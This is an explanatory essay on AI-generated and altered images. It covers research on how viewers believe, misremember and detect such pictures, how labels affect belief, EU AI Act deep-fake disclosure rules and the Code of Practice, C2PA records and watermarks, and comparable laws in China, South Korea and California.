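Each of these rules also requires staff to know where a picture came from. In February 2026 the German broadcaster ZDF showed unlabelled AI-generated footage in a news report about the US immigration agency ICE. It apologised and removed the footage, according to iRights.Lab's *prompt Ausgabe Februar 2026* (2026). Viewers of a report about a real agency's conduct had no reason to take the footage as an illustration of the kind of thing its agents do.

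### Scientific figures

Scientific papers often include generic illustrations and evidence on the same page. A diagram of a cell represents all cells of its kind, while the microscope photograph below it records one sample. Scientists rely on readers to tell the two apart, and an image model can produce something that looks like either.

In February 2024 the journal Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published a review with a diagram of a rat whose genitals were larger than the rest of its body. Many of the labels were nonsense words. The researchers had disclosed in the paper that they made the figures with Midjourney, but the journal retracted it within days. Li (2026) notes in *The Next Frontier* that it was one of two papers journals retracted that year over AI-generated figures with biologically impossible structures.

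The diagram was supposed to show what rats are like, and it got their anatomy wrong, so it cannot be defended on the grounds that it showed no particular rat. An anatomical diagram has to be right about the type, which makes it much easier to prove wrong than a picture of a flooded street, since almost any street can illustrate flooding. The rat was too absurd to mislead many people, and Li is more worried about realistic figures with subtle errors that reviewers fail to notice.

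In April 2026 the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a paper after finding that someone had used AI to manipulate a clinical image. Such an image is evidence about one patient, and a doctor reading the paper may compare it with a patient of her own. A small change to the edge of a lesion could matter more than the entire rat illustration, because the doctor can't work out from general knowledge of anatomy what that patient's lesion looked like.

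Li proposes that scientists say whether each image is a direct observation, a simulation or an illustration, and how they checked it. A "Made with AI" label would tell readers neither. A textbook could honestly print a generated picture of a rash to show students what to look for if a dermatologist had checked it, but in a report on a patient the same picture would be invented data.

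## What viewers believe, and what labels change

Scientists who label a figure as AI-generated, and editors who do the same for a picture of a flood, expect readers to rely on the image less. Psychologists have tested this expectation, often with hoaxes. They have also found that pictures that merely decorate a claim can affect whether people believe it, even when the pictures are genuine photographs.

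### Photographs that prove nothing

People are more likely to believe that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches if a photograph of a bowl of macadamias appears beside the claim, even though the photograph doesn't show whether the claim is true. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) called this effect "truthiness", a word borrowed from the comedian Stephen Colbert.

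In one of their experiments, 92 psychology students in New Zealand saw the names of 80 celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students had to decide quickly whether the claim "This famous person is alive" was true, and others judged "This famous person is dead". When a name was unfamiliar, a photograph made students more inclined to answer "true", whichever claim they were judging. A picture of a politician at a podium may be weak evidence that he is alive, but it can't also be evidence that he is dead. A repeat with 48 Canadian students gave a similar result.

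Another 54 students saw either photographs or short written descriptions of them, which listed details such as the person's hair, occupation and podium. The descriptions worked about as well as the photographs, so trust in photographs can't be the whole explanation. Newman and colleagues suggest that related details make a claim easier to imagine, and that people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In a final experiment, 70 students judged trivia claims like the one about macadamias, and the effect was clearest for difficult claims. Across the four experiments, the added picture or description accounted for 5 to 19 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained.

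*The truthiness of visual evidence* (The Jury Expert, 2013) reports that the effect persisted for up to two days. But Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), who replicated it several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, found that it varied with the setting in which people judged the claims. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues misled people about something they had witnessed, but adding photographs did not make those people answer "true" more often.

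This research bears on decorative illustration. Suppose an article says that flood damage has doubled in a county its readers have never heard of. A picture of a flooded street is no evidence for that, but it may make the claim easier to believe. Since written descriptions had the same effect as photographs, a generated picture probably would too, and so might a watercolour. If so, a label saying how the picture was made might not remove the effect, because the effect wouldn't depend on readers mistaking the picture for a record. This is only an inference, since the experiments used neither generated pictures nor labels.

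### False pictures and false memories

Pictures can also alter what people remember. In a 2002 experiment by Kimberley Wade and colleagues, adults looked at a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. Over three interviews, they also did exercises in which they imagined the ride. By the end, half had a complete or partial memory of the ride, which had never happened. The exercises make it hard to know how much of this the photograph caused.

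In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested how AI editing affects memory in 200 Americans, without any interviews. Participants looked through 24 pictures for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two more. After the game, one of four groups saw the original pictures again. A second group saw the same pictures after the researchers had used Photoshop's AI to change 12 of them, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. The other two groups saw short AI-generated videos made from either the original or the altered pictures. Everyone then answered questions about the originals.

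On the 12 pictures that mattered, people who had seen only the originals reported an average of 2.3 false memories, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen altered pictures and 4.6 for those who had seen videos of altered pictures. Those who had seen the videos were also about a fifth more confident in their false memories than those who had seen only the originals.

The second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image" in all four groups, so the experiment can't show whether the label helped. It does show that people misremembered despite it. They needed to know what had changed, which the label left out.

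Misremembering a photograph is a milder error than remembering a balloon ride that never took place. Someone who wrongly said that a bride was smiling in the original photograph had just seen an edited version in which she was, and may only have confused the two. But the same error could easily happen at home if a phone's software turns a frown into a smile and keeps only the edited version. Ten years later, the owner may have nothing else to remember the wedding by.

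A fake may not have to be visual to mislead people. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), 443 people learned about invented political scandals from homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or plain text. The videos planted false memories and in some cases lowered people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 per cent, but they were not consistently more effective than text.

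### Telling generated pictures from photographs

Estimates of how well people recognise AI-generated pictures range from very good to little better than chance. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, half of them real, and the participants classified 85 per cent correctly. In a similar test in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged 54 per cent.

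The difference probably has more to do with the pictures than with the viewers. Kim and Kim had two image models copy real portraits, whereas Pavão chose difficult cases. Someone who wants to deceive people can also generate fifty pictures and post the most convincing one, so Pavão's result may be the better guide to how well a careful hoax would work.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which collected about 750,000 judgements from 50,444 visitors to a website. In the main part of the study, visitors correctly identified generated pictures about 76 per cent of the time and photographs about 74 per cent of the time. For individual generated pictures, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. Generated portraits were harder to spot than generated pictures of a whole person,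 probably because a face against a blurred background leaves fewer places for a visible mistake.

Most of this research uses pictures of people. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) tested landscapes, interiors and architecture, which are closer to a picture of a flooded street. It found that viewers tended to be overconfident and that pictures from advanced models were becoming harder to detect. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised 58 per cent of generated pictures of everyday life but only 40 per cent of those showing "special scenarios". They correctly identified roughly 80 per cent of photographs in both categories, so they mistook generated pictures for photographs more often than the reverse.

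Age makes a large difference to how well people detect AI-generated portraits. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that people in their twenties classified 88.5 per cent of portraits correctly, compared with 65.9 per cent for people in their sixties. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and 0.2 among those using computers, though few older people took the test on a computer.

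Practice helps somewhat. In *Bridging the Gap*, seeing some examples raised people's accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent on generated pictures and from 78 to 82 per cent on photographs. The gain on photographs matters because people could spot more fakes simply by becoming suspicious of everything, but they would then misjudge more photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a half-hour lesson in which an expert showed US government analysts patterns in 50 generated pictures and seven real ones. The lesson also improved their judgement of both kinds.

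All these figures may overstate how well people spot fakes. Participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, and their only task was to look for signs of it, whereas someone scrolling through the news has no such warning. The pictures are also dated. Kim and Kim's come from models available in July 2025, and Kamali's from 2024.

Software can now do better than people on some of these tests. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models that can interpret pictures. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 generated portraits but also classified 23 per cent of the photographs as AI-generated, whereas people misclassified photographs and generated portraits about equally often. About a quarter of the models' answers changed at least once when the researchers changed the labelled examples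 they showed the models beforehand, partly because some models vary from run to run anyway.

### What a label does to belief in a hoax

If viewers can't reliably recognise generated pictures, labelling them is the obvious remedy. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated task, participants said how much they believed what the post implied.

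Every label reduced belief slightly. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw this label believed the post about as much as someone at the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could have been due to chance.

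The stronger effect of "Manipulated" makes sense, because the word implies an intent to deceive. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes earlier research in which people took "AI Generated" to describe how something was made, but took "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues combined the two messages in a label saying that AI had generated the picture and that it could mislead people. This label lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

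The simple "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. This doesn't show that they ignored the label, since people may share a picture because it is funny or obviously fake. But a labelled hoax may therefore spread as far as an unlabelled one, and it may lose its label as it spreads.

German participants responded differently to the wording. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. They asked whether the event in each picture had happened. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" lowered belief by almost the same amount, 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. However, the smaller print under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the picture. The experiment therefore shows that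 the warning added little once people knew about the AI, but not how a warning alone would affect belief.

### Labels on pictures that illustrate something true

All the pictures in Wittenberg's experiments were misleading, so any loss of belief made viewers more accurate. This doesn't hold for honest illustrations. If a true article about floods includes a picture of a street that is labelled as AI-generated, a reader should doubt that the street exists but has no new reason to doubt the article.

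*That's another doom I haven't thought about* comes closest to testing this case. The researchers held five focus groups and surveyed 1,354 people, who judged true and false claims accompanied by generated or human-made pictures. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with generated pictures, but they also made people more hesitant about true claims illustrated with labelled pictures.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same drawback in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels on AI-generated pictures in political news posts made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. By contrast, the two experiments on political images in *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed people's views about how an image was made but had no effect on how truthful they thought it was. The results might differ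 because the studies used different questions or pictures. On balance, an editor who labels an illustration should expect some readers to believe the article less, though perhaps only slightly.

Experiments with labelled text have also produced inconsistent results. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labelling an article as AI-generated made British adults think it less accurate but did not change their support for the policy it discussed. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Some readers saw a label naming the author as an AI or a human expert. Of these, 92 per cent believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them. ScienceBlog's *AI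 Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment with 433 people in which labels lowered trust in true posts about food safety and disease and raised it in false ones.

These results are a poor guide to illustrations because a label on a text describes where the claim itself came from, while a label on an illustration describes only the picture beside the claim. Readers may confuse the two. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention research in which people trusted accurate news headlines less when they carried an AI label, partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work. An editor could address that assumption with a more specific label, such as "AI-generated illustration. Our reporter wrote the article," though none of these experiments tested one.

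Labels can also affect pictures that don't have them. Once people have seen some pictures labelled "AI-generated", they may assume that the rest are photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.057 standard deviations more authentic, a small increase about a fifth of the size of the labels' direct effect. In separate analyses, the increase was statistically significant for real photographs, but for unlabelled generated pictures it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also reports that labelling only some pictures made the others seem more authentic.

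The survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found that AI labels made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. For example, someone could post a real photograph of last year's flood as a picture of today's, and it would correctly have no AI label. A viewer who has learned to look for the label may be easier to fool this way than one who has never heard of it.

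### Viewers who know that a video is fake

A label may fail because people overlook it or don't believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied people who did notice and believe a warning. In their second experiment, 275 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. Most then watched a one-minute video in which Carter seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw an actor playing Carter, others a deepfake with a different actor's face. Before the video, they saw no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that somebody had identified this video as a deepfake.

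The table shows how many people in each group thought Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group, slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, and only 10.4 per cent gave this answer. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but two other experiments gave similar results. In one, 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. A specific warning reduced the share who relied on the deepfake from 87.5 to 56 per cent.

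Many of those who relied on the video said they thought it was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning said it was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

Some of these participants may have reasoned well enough. Clark and Lewandowsky counted people as believing the warning even if they answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a video is probably fake, but might be a real confession, has some reason to lean towards guilt. Carter was also fictional, and the video was almost all that participants knew about him. They may have taken the confession as part of the story, much as film audiences judge a character guilty without thinking the actor committed a crime. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that their framing of the task might explain some of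 the effect.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with two experiments of 1,250 British participants each, about a fictional hit-and-run. Everyone read statements about the crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. Viewers who received a specific warning still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who saw no video did. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Combining the negative introduction with the warning removed only about half of the effect that the video had when the witness was introduced as a doctor and viewers received no warning.

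The warning in this study called the content "likely to be false", so it too left some room for doubt. Spearing and colleagues offer another explanation. People want a complete account of an event, and if the only suspect comes from a fake, they may keep blaming that suspect because they have no other. A correction that named the real driver might therefore work better than a label.

These percentages may not apply to generated illustrations. A confession or an accusation contains a specific claim about a named person, while a picture of a flooded street beside an essay may add nothing to what viewers already believe. The results are more relevant to a picture like the White House's version of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest. Some viewers might still have believed that she had cried even if the picture had been clearly labeled.

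### Genuine photographs that people take for fakes

People who learn to doubt pictures will sometimes doubt real ones. Kamali's participants mistook roughly a quarter of the real photographs for fakes, and at least one was called fake by 72 per cent of those who judged it. Participants called 63 per cent of the pictures fake at the start, but became less suspicious after seeing a few.

When most pictures are real, wrongly suspecting a quarter of the real ones produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 pictures in a news feed are AI-generated, and a viewer does as well as Kamali's participants. She will recognise about 8 of the 10 generated pictures but wrongly suspect about 23 of the 90 photographs, so roughly three-quarters of the pictures she takes for fakes will be genuine. She would probably be less suspicious of an ordinary news feed than of a test, but then she would also miss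 more fakes.

Suspicion can make people distrust a post even when it has no AI label. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that the more people thought AI had made a post, the less willing they were to believe or share it, though they still wanted to share some posts that they strongly suspected. A photojournalist could therefore lose readers because her picture looks too well composed, even if nobody accuses her of using AI.

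People sometimes publicly claim that real images are fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although other people's pictures and videos showed the same crowd. Police can make the same mistake. In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad with a faked video of them vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had altered the video, and the officer who had arrested her said he had relied on his "naked eye".

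In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, telling people that the real video of Carter was a deepfake reduced the share who relied on it to judge him guilty from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent. A guilty official who called a genuine recording fake might therefore persuade some viewers but not most. In the experiment with the vegan influencer, the same false warning lowered the share only from 83.3 to 78.9 per cent.

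General warnings cause a similar problem. The reminder that deepfakes exist made people less sure that Carter was guilty even when the video was real, although it didn't make them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings. If a newspaper prints "images on this site may be AI-generated" at the foot of every page, readers can't tell which pictures the warning applies to, and they have a reason to doubt the ones the newspaper's own photographers took.

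## Where the law makes disclosure compulsory

Since August 2026, a newspaper in the European Union that publishes certain AI-generated pictures has had to label each one clearly, where readers will notice the label as soon as they see the picture. A general notice at the foot of the page would not be enough. But many AI-generated pictures need no visible label, and some that must be labelled show nothing false.

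A disclosure law can apply because AI made a picture, because the picture looks authentic, or because somebody uses it to make a claim. If any use of AI triggers the duty, a publisher who puts an AI-generated watercolour of a flooded street on the cover of a novel has to disclose that AI made it. If an authentic appearance triggers the duty, the watercolour is exempt but a photorealistic version is not, and the law may also cover a composite that someone made by hand in Photoshop. If a claim triggers it, the novel's publisher doesn't have to disclose anything, but a resident who posts the photorealistic version as "Main Street today" has to say where it came from. Someone who posts a real photograph of last year's flood as today's may have to do the same.

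Whether a picture deceives depends mostly on what people use it to claim. A company that runs an image model knows that its model made the picture, but can't know how people will use it. EU law therefore gives the company and the people who publish the picture different duties.

### Providers mark, deployers label

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes two duties. Article 50(2) requires providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, to mark the system's output so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. This duty covers a cartoon dragon as well as a fake news photograph. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, to tell viewers when a picture is a "deep fake".

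According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool. Critics of Google's invisible watermark in Google Earth had made much the same point.

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Google Earth tool, launched on 30 July, would have qualified for the extra time if Google had offered it in the EU. Deployers got no extension, but they don't have to label deep fakes they generated before 2 August. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reads this exemption as applying even if they publish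 the deep fakes later. On that reading, a charity can keep using an unlabelled picture of an invented child that it generated in 2025.

Breaking either rule can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

The most obvious gap is that the Act does not apply at all to someone who generates deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. The resident who lies about Main Street therefore has no duty to label her picture, though she would have one if she regularly earned money from such posts. Platforms that only carry other people's pictures aren't deployers either. Nor is a company that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide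 whether to use AI. The disclosure duty also has an exception for uses that the law authorises for investigating crime, which might cover a European police force that published AI-generated portraits of suspects.

The duty thus falls mainly on organisations, which regulators can identify and fine, and does not cover many of the people most likely to lie. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, partly fills the gap. It requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to society. One measure it lists is prominently labelling pictures that falsely appear authentic, though platforms may choose other measures instead. These labels apply whatever tool someone used, so a platform could label the Beirut photograph with the copied smoke as readily as an AI-generated one.

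Deployers must label AI-generated text if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Pictures have no such exemption. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written report on a flood without a label once an editor has checked it, but must label a photorealistic AI-generated picture of the flood even if an editor has checked that too. The German Press Council made the same distinction when it reprimanded Lisa for its pictures of pasta but not for its recipes. The difference is justified because an editor can check each sentence of a report against the evidence and correct it, but checking a generated picture of a street cannot make it a record of a real one.

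### The four-part test for a deep fake

The AI Act defines a deep fake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The European Commission published its final Guidelines on how to apply this on 20 July 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Guidelines divide it into four criteria, all of which a picture must meet:

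- **Resemblance.** The picture must be highly similar to its subject, judging by characteristic or distinctive features. It doesn't have to be identical.
- **Existing.** The subject must exist, or be something that plausibly could exist or could have existed.
- **Type of subject.** The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. "Entities" here are animals and other living things, and "events" include scenes from history.
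- **False appearance.** The picture must be capable of misleading somebody about whether it is authentic or truthful.

Under the second criterion, "existing" includes people and things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic portrait of a woman who has never lived meets the criterion, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't. The Commission reads the word this way because the law is meant to reduce deception, and plausible inventions can deceive people too. Otherwise, a forger could avoid the duty by inventing an eyewitness instead of copying the face of a real one.

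The wording of the Act gives a court some grounds to disagree. A deployer is supposed to judge resemblance by comparing the picture with its subject, but an invented woman has no real counterpart. She resembles people in general, as nearly any photorealistic portrait does, so the first criterion hardly excludes anything once the second is this broad. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Deepfake labelling under the AI Act* discusses AI-generated pictures of Germans celebrating victory in the 2026 World Cup in a fictional place. The firm thinks these would probably not be deep fakes on a narrow interpretation, because they show neither real people nor a real place, but might be on a broader one. Reed Smith reports that many deployers waited for the final Guidelines before deciding what to label, partly because earlier drafts had defined deep fakes so broadly.

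The fourth criterion distinguishes authenticity, which concerns a picture's source and how someone made it, from truthfulness, which concerns whether what it shows is correct. A picture meets the criterion if it gives a false appearance of either one. If Main Street really is flooded and the local newspaper prints a generated picture of it, the newspaper must still label the picture because it falsely appears to be a photograph.

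The test is objective, so the deployer's intention makes no difference. An editor who meant a picture only as decoration has the same duty as one who hoped to fool people. The law is concerned with misleading people, which can be unintentional, and leaves deliberate deception to other rules. It applies whenever someone could be misled, even if nobody is. That standard would be harsh for judging whether someone lied, but it is reasonable for a rule that requires only a label. A regulator could rarely enforce the rule if it had to prove what an editor was thinking.

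A photorealistic picture is more likely to count as a deep fake, but its context can rule that out. The European Commission tells deployers to consider where they will show the picture, what message it conveys, who is likely to see it and what those people expect. In one of the Commission's examples, a television presenter walks through mountains and talks about melting glaciers, while an AI-altered background shows the ice retreating from its historical extent. This isn't a deep fake, presumably because viewers can tell that the retreat wasn't filmed as it happened behind her.

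Deployers can't assume an average viewer. If they can reasonably foresee that children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI will see a picture, disclosure may be compulsory even if it would mislead only those viewers. This fits evidence that people in their sixties are much worse than people in their twenties at recognising AI-generated portraits. But deployers only have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee given how they distribute the picture, so a company that puts one in its staff newsletter need not plan for an employee posting it publicly.

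### Film, advertising and the creative exception

Film audiences expect much of what they see to be artificial, so AI-generated special effects and background scenes in an ordinary film are usually not deep fakes. Real actors can perform in front of a generated prairie or ancient city without disclosure. But the European Commission says that AI-generated actors, digital replicas of real ones, and software that makes an actor look younger are likely to mislead. It says the same of inauthentic or untruthful scenes in documentaries.

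In advertising, the main concern is the product. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deep fake as long as the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the car. If AI makes the product itself look better than it is, the picture is a deep fake. A video with an AI-generated likeness of a celebrity influencer is also a deep fake. Mice that argue about cheese in human language are not a deep fake, because nobody will think they are real.

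Deployers must still disclose deep fakes that belong to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but they can do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could carry a notice in its opening credits instead of a label over the actor's face. The same rule covers an AI-altered picture that places a politician in an absurd scene to mock a decision.

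This exception is narrow. The category must be evident to viewers, and if a picture both informs and entertains, the deployer must treat it as information. An AI-generated video of realistic Holocaust scenes on social media doesn't qualify, nor does a non-satirical picture of celebrities doing things they never did. Reed Smith observes that none of the Guidelines' advertising examples gets the lighter treatment, although the Guidelines accept that an advertisement might sometimes be evidently creative.

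The White House called its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest a "meme". If an EU body published a similar picture, it would probably not qualify as satire, because the picture looked like news and gave viewers no sign of a joke. A label would not necessarily make such a picture lawful, because rules on privacy, personal images and defamation would still apply. Since 2 December, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, even if the images are labelled.

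### The Code of Practice and who signed it

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, describes exactly what a mark or label should look like, which neither Article 50 nor the Guidelines do. According to the Commission's online guide to the Code, also titled *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, in a process with more than 187 participants. In July the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for showing compliance. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they obey the law, and may face more questions from regulators.

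Providers who sign the first part agree to mark each picture in at least two ways, with a signed record in the file and an invisible watermark. Together, these marks and the provider's detection tool should still work after ordinary treatment such as cropping, compression, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as that is technically feasible. Providers must also let the public check pictures, normally free of charge.

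Deployers who sign the second part agree to put a visible label on each deep fake, with the letters "AI" as its main element. The Commission offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified", because people in its tests found labels with such a word clearer. Viewers should notice the label without clicking, and it should normally be part of the picture. For video, signatories agree to repeat the label at intervals where possible, partly so that it appears in clips. Repeating it avoids much of the problem with showing a single notice at the start of a re-enactment.

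According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the part for providers and 219 signed the part for deployers. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. The deployers include Getty Images, Lufthansa, Bulgari, several branches of the advertising agency McCann, and news sites such as Delfi in Lithuania.

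Midjourney, whose model generated the notorious rat, is not on the list. Neither is xAI, whose chatbot Grok was one of two that reproduced the tears in the arrest picture almost exactly. If both companies offer their models in the EU, they have the same legal duties as everyone else, so their absence doesn't show that they leave pictures unmarked. The large international news agencies are missing too, perhaps because they already have rules against publishing generated pictures as news.

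### Signed records and watermarks

IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, points out that C2PA is the only existing technology that meets the Code's description of a signed record. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity maintains C2PA. A C2PA record is a small block of data inside an image file. It contains statements such as "an AI model generated this picture", usually with the name of the program and the time.

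Two steps protect the record from tampering. The program first calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and puts it in the record. It then signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record, then recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the record. The check fails if someone has swapped the picture or rewritten a statement. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its own record and keep the earlier ones, so viewers can follow the picture's history.

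The signature makes changes to the record detectable, but people can still remove the record. A screenshot is a new file that doesn't include it. Social media platforms often discard it when they compress a picture, and anybody can delete it with free software.

A watermark is harder to remove because it is in the pixels. In a simple version, each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and a program makes a randomly chosen half of the pixels brighter by 1 and the rest darker by 1. Nobody can see the change, but anyone with the secret list of which pixels were brightened can compare the average brightness of the two groups. The averages will be almost equal in an unmarked picture and differ by about 2 in a marked one. In a typical picture with a million pixels, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.3, so the mark is easy to detect.

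Cropping or shrinking the picture would defeat this simple mark, because the list would no longer match the pixels. SynthID, Google's watermark, uses two neural networks instead of a fixed list. One makes tiny changes to the picture, and the other learns to recognise them, even after cropping or compression. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA among the companies working with Google on such tools.

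Even a watermark like this can be lost. A forger can heavily blur or distort a picture, or have another image model redraw it with small changes throughout, which may replace the marked pixels. IPTC says that no current technique meets all four of the AI Act's requirements, which are that marking be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Because detection tools have not been interoperable, fact-checkers have had to upload a suspicious picture to one company's checker after another. Signatories of the Code have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection tools work together.

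Either kind of mark is easy to misread. If a checker finds nothing, the picture may be a photograph, or it may come from a model that adds no watermark. A mark showing that AI was involved doesn't mean the event was invented. If a photographer uses an AI program to remove a lamp post from a genuine picture of an atrocity, the result may carry the same watermark as a wholly generated scene, and an official could cite that watermark to dismiss the atrocity.

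Some cameras now sign their photographs, which gives a viewer good evidence that light from a scene formed the picture. If Gardner had owned one at Gettysburg, the times in his files would have shown which picture of the dead soldier he took first, but not that he had moved the body or that the man was not a sharpshooter. A camera will also sign a photograph of a screen displaying a generated picture. In 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make it sign a picture it had not taken.

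A valid record therefore supports a claim about a file's origin, but a viewer needs other evidence about what the picture shows. The European Commission accepts the same limit for visible labels. According to the Code, they indicate that a picture is artificial in origin and are not meant to show how trustworthy it is.

### China, South Korea and California

Under China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, using AI triggers duties for nearly everyone involved. Companies that generate pictures must add a hidden label to the file, and a visible one where the picture could confuse the public. Users who post AI-generated pictures must declare them. Private individuals are not exempt, so the resident of Main Street would have to make this declaration. A user can ask for a copy without a visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the company must keep a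 record for at least six months.

Platforms in China also have to check what people upload. If a picture's hidden label identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must mark it as such. If there is no hidden label but the user declares that the picture is AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it marks the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. These rules cover many pictures that the EU's rule for deployers misses. But detection software makes mistakes, so platforms will also mark some genuine photographs as suspected.

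South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to indicate that AI made the output. If the output is hard to distinguish from reality, they must do so in a way people can clearly recognise. As in the EU, the disclosure may be less intrusive for artistic works. But the duty falls on businesses that provide AI products and services, so a magazine that merely uses such a product to illustrate an article is not responsible under this law, whereas in the EU it would be a deployer.

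California's AB 723, in force since 1 January 2026, is narrower and comes closest to regulating claims. Estate agents who advertise a property with a digitally altered picture must say so on or next to it and give a link or code that leads to the original. The rule covers changes to furniture, walls, lawns and the view from a window, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. Adjustments to lighting, colour or sharpness are exempt if they don't change how the property looks.

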